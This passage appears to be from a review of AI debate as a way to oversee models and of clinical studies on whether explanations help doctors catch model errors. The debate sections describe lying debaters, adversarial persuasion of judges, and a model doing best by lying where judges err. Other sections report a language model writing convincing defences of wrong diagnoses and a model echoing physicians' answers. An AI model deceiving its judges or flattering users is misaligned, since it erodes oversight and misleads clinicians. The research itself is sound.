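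Irving and colleagues describe this result as an analogy. Most diagnoses don't reduce to a single record, because a doctor usually combines several weak signs. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each sign, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence, but they expect people to find such arguments hard to judge.

Even if truthful debaters have a high average win rate, a model that can predict which questions judges get wrong does best by lying on those questions and telling the truth on the rest.

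### Debating a digit, one pixel at a time

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two programs had access to the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, received only the pixels they revealed. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels from the pen strokes, up to a total of four or six. The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels.

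| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, judge correct | Debate, liar may change its answer | Debate, liar commits to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column looks best partly because the judge chose between only two digits, while in the other columns it chose among all ten. The like-for-like gain with six pixels is therefore from 59.4% to 74.4%. But the last column is also stricter in one way, because it counts an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge.

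With six pixels, lying still won on about one image in nine. In most of these cases the liar claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink. The best evidence that a digit isn't an 8 is a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. For the same reason, debaters in a medical debate would need to be able to cite normal results and absent signs.

The programs searched thousands of possible continuations before each move and could consult the judge network during the search. This approximates perfect play against a judge whose reactions are fully known. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate photographs of cats and dogs. They found it extremely difficult to lie in these debates, but they played only informally.

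### Two agents argue over a sepsis dose

In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) applied debate to the treatment of sepsis. They used the records of 18,585 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of past intensive-care stays, and divided each stay into four-hour blocks. Each block contains 44 facts about the patient, such as heart rate, urine output and age. For each block, a program chooses one of 25 treatments, each pairing one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

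The researchers trained the program by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to maximize a numerical reward. It earned 15 points if the patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died, with smaller rewards along the way for changes in organ failure and lactate. A baseline program learned from these rewards alone, while a second program also learned from debates.

In each debate, one agent argues for the second program's dose and another for the baseline's. They take turns citing facts from the patient's record, three each, and can't repeat or invent any. The judge sees the two doses and the six facts but not the other 38. If it gives the second program's dose the higher score, that program earns 5 points, and if it prefers the baseline's, the program loses 5. Identical doses earn nothing. The total reward is

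reward = (1 − λ) × treatment reward + λ × debate reward

The developers choose λ, which sets how much the debate counts toward the total reward. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the treatment reward for a block is −1. Winning the debate brings the total to 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 5 = 0.5, and losing it brings the total to −2. The program ignores the debates when λ is 0 and learns only from them when λ is 1.

The judge is a neural network that gives each dose a score J based on the cited facts. The probability that it prefers dose A to dose B is

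P(A over B) = e^J(A) / (e^J(A) + e^J(B))

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. To train the judge, Sukovic and Radanovic paired the dose a patient received with one of the other 24 doses, chosen at random, showed the judge six random facts, and labelled the real dose as the better one. No clinician compared any doses, so the judge's preferences come from an assumption that the treating clinician was always right.

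The agents learned to choose facts that would win over this judge. For 1,000 test cases, the researchers measured how often it favoured the clinician's dose:

| How the six facts were chosen | Judge favours the clinician's dose |
|---|---|
| At random (full test set) | 65% |
| Highest Shapley values | about 70% |
| By a trained agent arguing for the clinician's dose | nearly 90% |
| Three by an agent trained in debate, three by an adversary | about 85% |
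| Three by an agent trained alone, three by an adversary | 38% |

We can learn little about finding the truth from the figure of nearly 90%, because the agent already knew which dose to argue for and had no opponent. The last two rows are more informative because they include an adversary, another agent trained to win the judge over to the wrong dose. The agent that had learned to argue alone lost to the adversary most of the time, while agents that had trained against an opponent won about 85% of the cases. The lone agent had to name its three facts first, but a version that alternated with the adversary did even worse, so going first probably doesn't explain the failure.

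This is good evidence for training with an opponent. It is weaker evidence that the honest debater wins in medicine, because the wrong dose was random and could be far from anything a doctor would consider.

Comparisons with Shapley values also need care because the two methods have different goals. Shapley values are meant to show which facts influenced the program's choice of dose, whereas the debaters never see the program's computation and learned which facts influence the judge. If the program chose a dose because of the patient's lactate, an agent may still cite urine output because the judge finds it more convincing. The six facts would then justify the dose without faithfully explaining how the program chose it.

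The debate reward changes which doses the program chooses. As λ rose from 0.25 to 1, the share of cases in which the two programs' doses tied fell from about 49% to 35%, and the judge increasingly favoured the second program in the remaining cases. Sukovic and Radanovic report almost no loss of performance from this. Programs trained with a judge that saw all 44 facts instead of six agreed with clinicians' choices about as often, though the full record's advantage in estimated outcomes grew as λ rose.

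The program never treated a patient, so all the estimates of its performance are retrospective. The researchers used past patients' outcomes, giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the program would have chosen. Mortality was lowest where clinicians' doses were close to the program's, but patients who need unusual doses may be sicker to begin with. A different judge, trained on real clinicians' comparisons, might have rewarded different doses.

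### Arguing over what a classifier saw

Debaters can also argue about a prediction a model has already made. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) cites the interviews by Lakkaraju and colleagues as one reason to explain models through dialogue. In the paper's method, one agent argues for the class a classifier ranked first and the other for the class it ranked second. The agents take turns putting forward arguments, each of which is a visual pattern that the software has learned to associate with one of the classes.

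Each agent has its own small classifier, which it uses to interpret the other's arguments. If a new pattern lowers an agent's confidence in the predicted class, the agent treats the pattern as an attack on the prediction, and otherwise as support. The exchange is "free" because the two agents may disagree about whether a pattern attacks or supports the prediction. In the paper's example, two agents discuss whether to eat at a pizzeria. One mentions pineapple as a reason to stay away, but the other likes pineapple and takes it as a reason to go.

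The exchange ends when the agents agree or when new patterns add little to earlier ones. Consensus is the share of images on which the agents end up agreeing. The persuasion rate is the share on which the second agent ends with the first agent's initial view. It can be higher than consensus because the first agent may have changed its view in the meantime.

One might expect an explanation to be better when the agents agree more often, but the results don't support this. Kori and colleagues trained some classifiers on correct labels and others after randomly switching 10% of the labels:

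| Images and network | Consensus, correct labels | Consensus, switched labels | Persuasion, correct labels | Persuasion, switched labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces, DenseNet-121 | 24% | 44% | 27% | 41% |
| Animal faces, ResNet-18 | 57% | 89% | 48% | 56% |
| Human faces, DenseNet-121 | 42% | 54% | 33% | 50% |
| Human faces, ResNet-18 | 31% | 90% | 24% | 53% |

Both measures were higher for the worse classifiers. Kori and colleagues attribute this to patterns of one class ending up in the other's collection, which makes it easier for the agents to agree. A doctor who took consensus as a sign of a reliable diagnosis would therefore be misled.

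The method did better on faithfulness. For DenseNet-121 networks trained on correct labels, a stand-in classifier that used only the patterns from the exchange matched the original's predictions on 96% to 99% of images. In an adapted version of the same test, heat maps and similar methods scored 54% to 74%. All the images were of animal and human faces, and Kori and colleagues mention medical data only as future work. Nobody judged the exchanges, so the study can't show whether a person would learn anything from them.

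### People as judges of Covid claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 members of the US public judge debates about Covid-19, though not about patients. Half the participants held mainstream views about Covid-19 and half were sceptical. They judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The correct answers came from journal articles.

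In the debates, one copy of the language model GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds. Both cited sources, and the participant could question either. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

| Participants | Debate, correct before and after | Single adviser, correct before and after |
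|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for both people with mainstream views and sceptics. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 15.2 points for the mainstream group, but this is the difference between their final scores with debate and with a single adviser. The same difference for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

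Debate mainly helped people with mainstream views keep correct answers. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Participants' confidence was also closer to their accuracy after a debate. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the truth (lower is better), was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for the single adviser. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so even after a debate, participants' confidence was only slightly more informative than that.

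How debate compares with a single adviser depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. We can calculate from the detailed results that participants ended up correct in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded to each argument in the same way but the adviser was right 80% of the time, they would be correct in about 75% of sessions, which is better than with debate. The two methods would do equally well if the adviser were right about 70% of the time.

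Hospitals would presumably buy only software that is right more than half the time. Debate protects people from a bad adviser, but if the rules require two different answers, a second model also argues against good advisers. Irving and colleagues' version avoids this problem when both debaters settle on the same answer.

### Better judges, or only more movable ones

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared people and AI models as judges. The 507 human participants were non-experts, and about half held a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each then judged a more specific pair of claims about the same topic before and after an intervention. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three turns of up to 100 words.

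People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate on the claims (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The increase after debate looks large partly because that group started lower. Its final accuracy was about nine points above the other group's and less than eight points above guessing.

Votes worked better than single judges. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

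For AI judges, the effect of debate depended on the model:

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but the other two changes probably aren't. The paper's title refers to how judgements changed, not to how accurate they were. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were still far more accurate than people after the debate, probably because their training data had included the relevant facts, so they had less to learn from the debaters and more accuracy to lose.

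These results make it risky to generalise from the neural-network judge in the sepsis study to a doctor. They may also explain why experiments on debate disagree. Carro and colleagues review earlier work in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer directly when debaters and judge had the same information. The claims used in their own study were about science and technology, and no subject experts had checked them.

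### What would happen on a ward

None of the studies discussed here had clinicians judge debates about patients. We can still ask how the rules would cope with difficult cases.

More fluid might support the blood pressure of a septic patient with a weak heart, but it could also flood her lungs, and two good doctors might choose different doses. Neither debater would have a lie to expose, yet one must still win if the debate is a zero-sum game. In the sepsis study, a dose that scored 2.01 against 2.00 earned the same 5 points as one that won by a wide margin. Sukovic and Radanovic also tried a reward based on the margin, but their agents then held up slightly less well against an adversary. The judge's task was also harder when they paired the clinician's dose with a neighbouring one instead of a random one, and it is on these close choices that a doctor might want advice.

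Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater argue that nobody can settle the question, and having the judge reward this if the opponent can't show otherwise. This is hard to balance, because if such arguments win too easily, every debate will end in "we can't know". The sepsis game didn't allow this kind of argument, so an agent couldn't argue for waiting for a blood culture before changing the dose.

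A different problem arises when the decisive fact isn't in the record. The doctor in the earlier example held off on antibiotics because she knew that the woman had just had a seizure. The 44 facts in the sepsis study don't include seizures, so neither agent could have mentioned hers. Irving and colleagues compare such a question to a debate about a coin that nobody will ever reveal. The doctor does know the decisive fact, although debate usually assumes that the judge knows less than the debaters. Rahman and colleagues' participants could ask questions, but the judge in the sepsis game only gives a verdict, so the doctor couldn't tell the debaters about the seizure.

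Time is the other constraint. Sessions in the Covid study averaged 11 minutes, which is too long for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Time pressure may also worsen belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems plausible. Sukovic and Radanovic cite an experiment that found this effect, but Irving and colleagues mention a later one that did not.

Developers could hold the debates in advance, during training, and show the doctor only the resulting recommendation, as Irving and colleagues intended. This would save time, but the doctor would have nothing to question. If they also showed her the six cited facts beside the recommended dose, she could read them in moments. But the agents would have picked those facts to persuade a neural network, and Sukovic and Radanovic didn't test whether such facts would help a doctor choose a better dose.

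## Whether questioning a model improves clinicians' decisions

Doctors can trust a program more and still make just as many mistakes, so researchers have to count decisions to find out whether explanations help. Suppose a diagnostic program is right in 85 of 100 cases. Without explanations, clinicians follow 80 of its right answers and correct 6 of its 15 errors. With explanations, they follow 84 right answers and correct 2 errors:

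| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 85) | 80 | 84 |
| Errors corrected (of 15) | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 86 | 86 |
| Errors that get past the clinician | 9 | 13 |

With explanations, the clinicians accept the program's answers more often, so they would probably report more trust in it. Their accuracy is unchanged because they accept four more of its wrong answers but reject four fewer of its right ones. If the wrong answers are missed melanomas and the right ones spare healthy people a biopsy, the explanations do more harm than good. A study that measures only trust or only overall accuracy can't detect this harm.

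### More trust, same accuracy

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, observed a similar pattern. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs, first alone, then with a program's diagnosis, and finally with an explanation as well. The static explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as thick branched lines, and outlined where the program had found them.

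| | Alone (109 clinicians) | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (average for melanomas and moles) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the program | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the program was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The model's diagnosis alone made clinicians more accurate. Adding the explanation raised their confidence by about 12% and their trust by about 18%, but the small rise in accuracy could be due to chance. The rise in agreement with wrong diagnoses could also be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 1 percentage point to a rise of 11. Everyone went through the three stages in the same order, so trust may also have grown with familiarity.

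*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment in which 223 physicians read X-rays and received advice on them, with and without marks showing what the advice referred to. The marks made physicians who weren't radiologists more accurate, but hardly changed their confidence in their diagnoses. The review lists this experiment under "no effect" because it sorts studies by their effect on trust.

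Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies and rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all of them. Explanations raised trust in five of the studies, made no difference in three and had mixed effects in two.

Some studies cannot test whether clinicians follow wrong advice because they present none. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV-care clinicians about a prototype that displayed fixed, illustrative risk levels instead of live predictions. The clinicians described what would make them trust such a tool, and many wanted it to account for patients' social circumstances, but the study could not measure reliance.

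### Four conditions for catching an error

The case for interactive explanation is partly that questioning a model exposes its mistakes. For any one mistake, four things have to go right in turn:

1. The explanation is faithful, so it reflects whatever went wrong in the model.
2. It looks different from the explanation of a right answer.
3. The clinician notices the difference.
4. She changes her decision because of it.

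Suppose each step succeeds for 80% of the errors that reach it. Clinicians who question the model would then catch 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of the errors, about 6 of the 15 in the example above. Asking questions should help mainly with the second and third steps. A what-if query can reveal that a diagnosis hardly depends on the finding it should depend on, even if a bar chart explaining the same model's output looks normal.

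Clinicians may not be able to tell whether the first condition holds. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 anaesthesia and intensive-care physicians in Vienna read the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each one's chance of survival. They then saw an estimate that they believed came from one of two AI systems, and gave a final estimate. Both "systems" displayed the same number for a given patient, but one added a static chart supposedly showing the factors behind it. The chart's values were randomly generated, so the explanation was not faithful to any model.

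When the researchers asked months later, those who remembered the systems gave the one with the chart a median trust rating of 7 out of 10 and the other a 4. Their decisions showed no such preference. Laxar and colleagues measured how far each physician had moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A physician who first estimates 40%, sees advice of 70% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of one third. The median weight was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The random chart therefore seems to have gained physicians' trust without changing how much they relied on the advice, and the similar weights don't show that physicians recognized that the chart was random.

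### A fluent defence of a wrong diagnosis

A language model can write a convincing explanation whether an answer is right or wrong, which undermines the second condition. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with skin photographs in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. An image classifier made each diagnosis, and participants saw it in one of four static formats: with only the classifier's confidence, with a heat map, with similar photographs, or with a paragraph by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

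GPT-4V received the classifier's diagnosis and wrote reasons for it. It could describe the photograph, but not how the classifier had reached its diagnosis. When the classifier called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma. GPT-4V rarely described features that were absent, and more often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

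In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training classified 12 photographs as melanoma or harmless mole. The classifier was always right on ten and wrong on two. Compared with people's own first answers, its advice changed their accuracy by:

| What people saw with the diagnosis | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
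| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language-model text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The text made people follow the classifier more, whether the classifier was right or wrong. It did the most harm when the classifier was wrong, but the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong, so the text also produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for confidence alone. We can calculate from the table that, if people reacted in the same way, the text would give the best overall accuracy of the four whenever the classifier is right more than about 62% of the time. Choosing an explanation by average accuracy would therefore mean choosing the one that lets the most errors through.

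In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy with any of the four explanations, and Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient. But their first choice had been right only 11.5% of the time without advice, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

Xu and colleagues tried to account for the task's difficulty by also giving it to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were correct only on photographs that the classifier also got right. Students were more often deferential than physicians, which fits the idea that experience protects against deference. But the label is unreliable when each participant sees only two or three classifier errors. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time would get two such photographs wrong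 about 78% of the time even without any influence from the classifier.

The physicians lost much more accuracy by not using good advice. The classifier was right on about four in five photographs, but with its help the physicians' first choice was right only about a third of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three choices about 60% of the time. Of the four explanations, language-model text improved their first choices the least, although that difference could be due to chance. It did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

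### Noticing an error and acting on it

Clinicians may miss a model's error even when an explanation points to it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave hospital clinicians advice from deliberately biased models. Some also got heat maps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

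Two studies in the review by Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest why. In interviews, physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs said they skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant, or that would delay a decision. Others misread them, or read them only to confirm what they already thought. In a follow-up with 41 practitioners, explanations made them more inclined to accept recommendations but didn't help them identify the wrong ones.

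Doubting a model may not lead a clinician to a different decision. The quality testers in the study by Adebayo and colleagues often saw that a heat map looked wrong but still did not firmly reject the model. A clinician may also start with the right answer and then switch to the software's wrong one.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how often this happened to 28 pathology experts, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a program's estimate, outlines of the cells it had detected and example images that explained the estimate. These explanations were static too. An expert's estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum share of tumour cells needed for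 direct DNA sequencing.

In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the program, an expert switched to the program's side of the 25% line. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate would be higher if it covered only the estimates where the expert had been right and the program was wrong, since this kind of failure can occur only there.

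The program brought estimates closer to the truth on average, even though it did more harm than good among these 67 switches. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when experts had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. Some of the switches might have happened without the program, since an expert who says 24% one day could easily say 27% two weeks later, and the study had no group that repeated the task without it.

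### Meeting the software halfway

The pathologists rarely adopted the program's number outright. Their final estimates gave a weight of about 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the program's. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring: seeing a number tends to pull a person's own estimate towards it. For example, an expert who says 20% and then sees 40% would move 44% of the way, to 28.8%, which is enough to cross the 25% line.

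The physicians in Laxar's study behaved similarly. They left their estimate unchanged in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway towards the advice. Averaging two estimates is sensible if they are independent and equally good, but for reliance to be appropriate, the weight given to advice should fall towards zero when the advice is bad. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave poor advice less weight than good advice but were still drawn towards it.

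Experts relied more on the program under time pressure, and the weight they gave it rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. More experienced experts relied on the program less. Experts relied on it more when they felt confident while using it, so confidence after seeing advice is a poor sign that someone has checked it.

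### Physicians who could reply

None of these explanations let clinicians ask questions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) ran the only randomised trial covered here in which physicians could converse with the model, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse a case, compare its conclusions with the physician's, and criticise both. The system presented the comparison as a table of diagnoses, showing who had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. It then invited the physician to discuss anything she liked.

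In an hour, 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then saw the analysis and could revise. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

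| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the abstract) |

Both groups with AI clearly did better than physicians with ordinary resources. However, the 75% for ordinary resources comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, not from a separate group, so part of that group's improvement to 82% may come from looking at the same case twice. This doesn't affect the first-opinion group's 85%.

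Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between physicians with AI and AI alone. AI alone scored highest, but the comparison included only 30 AI answers, so the trial could have missed a real difference. It provides no evidence that physicians with AI did better than AI alone. The paper gives the AI's score as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The abstract's figure is probably the rounded median, but the physicians' scores beside it are averages, so 87% is the better figure to compare with them.

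The second opinion improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, in 52 of 146 cases and lowered it in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 lost one point out of four and the other lost two. The rise from 75% to 82% doesn't show these losses. The trial used written cases, so we don't know whether any of these changes would have harmed a patient.

Everett and colleagues also could not measure how much the conversation contributed, because they did not assign anyone to a version without dialogue. Fourteen of the 43 physicians in the second-opinion group and three of the 27 in the other group wrote nothing beyond the required input. All 14 in the second-opinion group still changed an answer, so reading the AI's analysis was enough to prompt a change.

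One exchange shows how a question can catch an error. A physician noticed that the AI had said the patient had a fever, when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. When the physician pointed this out, the AI immediately agreed. The physician needed only a statement about the patient that could be checked against the record, not a faithful explanation. But a model that agrees so readily might also agree with a physician who is wrong, as language models seemed to do in the sessions run by Mestha and colleagues.

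An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant benefit for physicians. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to their collaborative design. Experience with generative AI could also explain some of it, since 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one.

To isolate the effect of questioning, researchers would have to give two groups the same model and the same first explanation, and let only one group reply. They would also need many cases in which the model is wrong. If questioning raised the share of errors that clinicians correct from 40% to 60%, detecting this reliably would take roughly 95 errors per group by a standard calculation, or about 630 cases per group if the model is wrong 15% of the time. Everett and colleagues had 254 cases in all.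 Adding errors would allow a smaller trial, but clinicians who keep meeting errors may become more suspicious than they would be on a ward. Slack and colleagues compared chat with a dashboard using the same model, but tested only whether people could read off facts about the model.

### Who should go first

If AI advice sways clinicians, one remedy is to have them decide before they see it, as Xu and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, half the participants saw the advice first and then reconsidered without it, and the other half decided alone first. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders in either experiment. The detailed results therefore support a weaker claim than the abstract, which reports that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both physicians and lay people when the AI was wrong.

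The share of deferential participants did rise when the AI went first. Among lay people the rise averaged 8.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Among physicians the largest rise was 19 points, in those who saw language-model text. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, so that is a difference of about four people, and the label used to classify participants as deferential is unreliable.

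In Everett's trial, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 3 points higher overall than those who consulted it later, which could be chance, and 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which probably isn't. The likely reason is that the AI alone scored about 12 points higher than physicians using ordinary resources, so whatever increased its influence also tended to raise their scores. In a hospital whose software performs worse than its doctors, consulting it first could be expected to lower their scores.

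Clinicians who decide first can still be swayed by advice they see afterwards. The physicians in Laxar's study wrote down their own estimates just before seeing the advice, and they still typically revised their estimates a third of the way towards it.

Letting the physician go first can also bias the software. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted their answers into GPT-4 together with the case, and GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group, matched by patient. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 cases where it had seen them, but in only 1 of the 29 where it hadn't. This is a serious fault in a second opinion, because the doctor may take the AI's agreement as independent support when it has partly copied her list.

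The fault looks easy to fix. Developers could have the model analyse the case in a separate session before it receives the physician's answer, while the physician works without seeing the model's analysis. Both would then commit to an opinion before comparing answers. Everett and colleagues intended something like this, but relied on an instruction that the model didn't always follow.

### Making clinicians look again

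Another remedy is to show evidence against a diagnosis as well as for it. The paragraphs in Xu's experiments only supported the classifier's answer, whereas the table in Everett's trial also listed findings that didn't fit. Such findings give a clinician something specific to check, even if she doesn't know what to ask. In a study by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, lay people judging claims about Covid-19 were also misled less when they heard both sides than when they heard a single adviser who was wrong half the time.

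No study of physicians has yet separated the table's effect from that of the rest of the system. The AI failed to produce the table in 10% of second-opinion cases. The physicians also had to write down evidence for and against each of their diagnoses in every condition, including when they worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show what happens without that requirement.

Displaying the model's uncertainty seems less promising. When Chanda and colleagues told clinicians that the program's diagnosis was uncertain, their average trust in the program was 6.96 out of 10, compared with 6.95 when the diagnosis was certain. Their confidence in their own diagnosis fell only slightly. Xu and colleagues suggest showing uncertainty to lay users, but in their experiment, people who saw only a diagnosis and a confidence figure still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the classifier was wrong.

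The researchers who interviewed the cancer prescribers then worked with eight participants to design ways of slowing people down. The software could ask for confirmation before acting on a decision, or suggest an alternative the clinician would not have expected. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe these as proposals, without evidence that they improve decisions. They also have a drawback, because several practitioners in the same research said they would be reluctant to use a tool that took so much mental effort. The research also found that "long and redundant explanations make participants skip them".

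It would take less effort to interrupt clinicians only when the AI has changed their assessment. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion when the change is significant. In the pathology study, a rule flagging every switch to the program's side of the 25% line would have sent 67 of 560 estimates (12%) to another expert. In more than half of those, the first expert had been right and the program wrong. The rule works only if the software has recorded the clinician's initial assessment, which is a better argument for having clinicians decide first than the accuracy results so far. The rule would not catch a mistake that the expert and the program had both made, because the expert would have had no reason to switch.

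## Whether explanation should be required, and who is responsible

Static explanations have not reliably helped clinicians catch a model's mistakes, and no trial has isolated the effect of being able to ask questions, so a hospital could fairly ask why it should require explanations at all. In a 2021 paper, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called the current methods a "false hope" for healthcare. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They summarise the 2021 paper as arguing that explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general but can't confirm that a single prediction is right, because the user often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and relies on intuition instead.

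When a heat map highlights the kidney on a scan, a doctor may assume that the network recognised the kidney, but the map would look the same if the network had responded to something else in that area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) found that all seven heat-map methods it tested were significantly worse than a human benchmark at locating disease. According to Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, the researchers concluded that such maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Some of the misplaced maps may have accurately shown what the network used, since a network can rely on the wrong part of an X-ray, but a doctor can't tell from one map whether the map or the model is at fault. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, still lists instability, limited fidelity and too little clinical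 validation among the weaknesses of these methods.

Babic and colleagues add that reading an explanation produced after a model's output can give people the false impression that they understand the model better. They call this "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

The alternative is to rely on validation for safety, which means testing how well the model performs on patients. McCoy and colleagues point out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they work. By the same reasoning, a hospital could use a model that nobody can explain. Explanations could still be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends.

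### What a good average leaves out

Cinà and colleagues agree that every medical model needs thorough testing, but they see no need to choose between testing a model and explaining it. They also point out that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated.

A model's high accuracy in testing may not show how reliable it is for a particular patient. Suppose a model is right on 95% of 10,000 test scans. It is wrong on 60 of the 200 scans that show a surgical clip, and on 440 of the other 9,800. A doctor whose patient has a clip needs to know about the 30% error rate for such scans, but the hospital's report gives only the overall accuracy of 95%.

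More validation would reveal this fault if somebody thought to count patients with clips separately. An explanation might reveal it to a doctor who notices that the model keeps responding to the clip. Cinà and colleagues want individual users to help monitor models in this way. They think it will work better with health records than with images, because a glucose value, unlike a pixel, has a clear meaning on its own.

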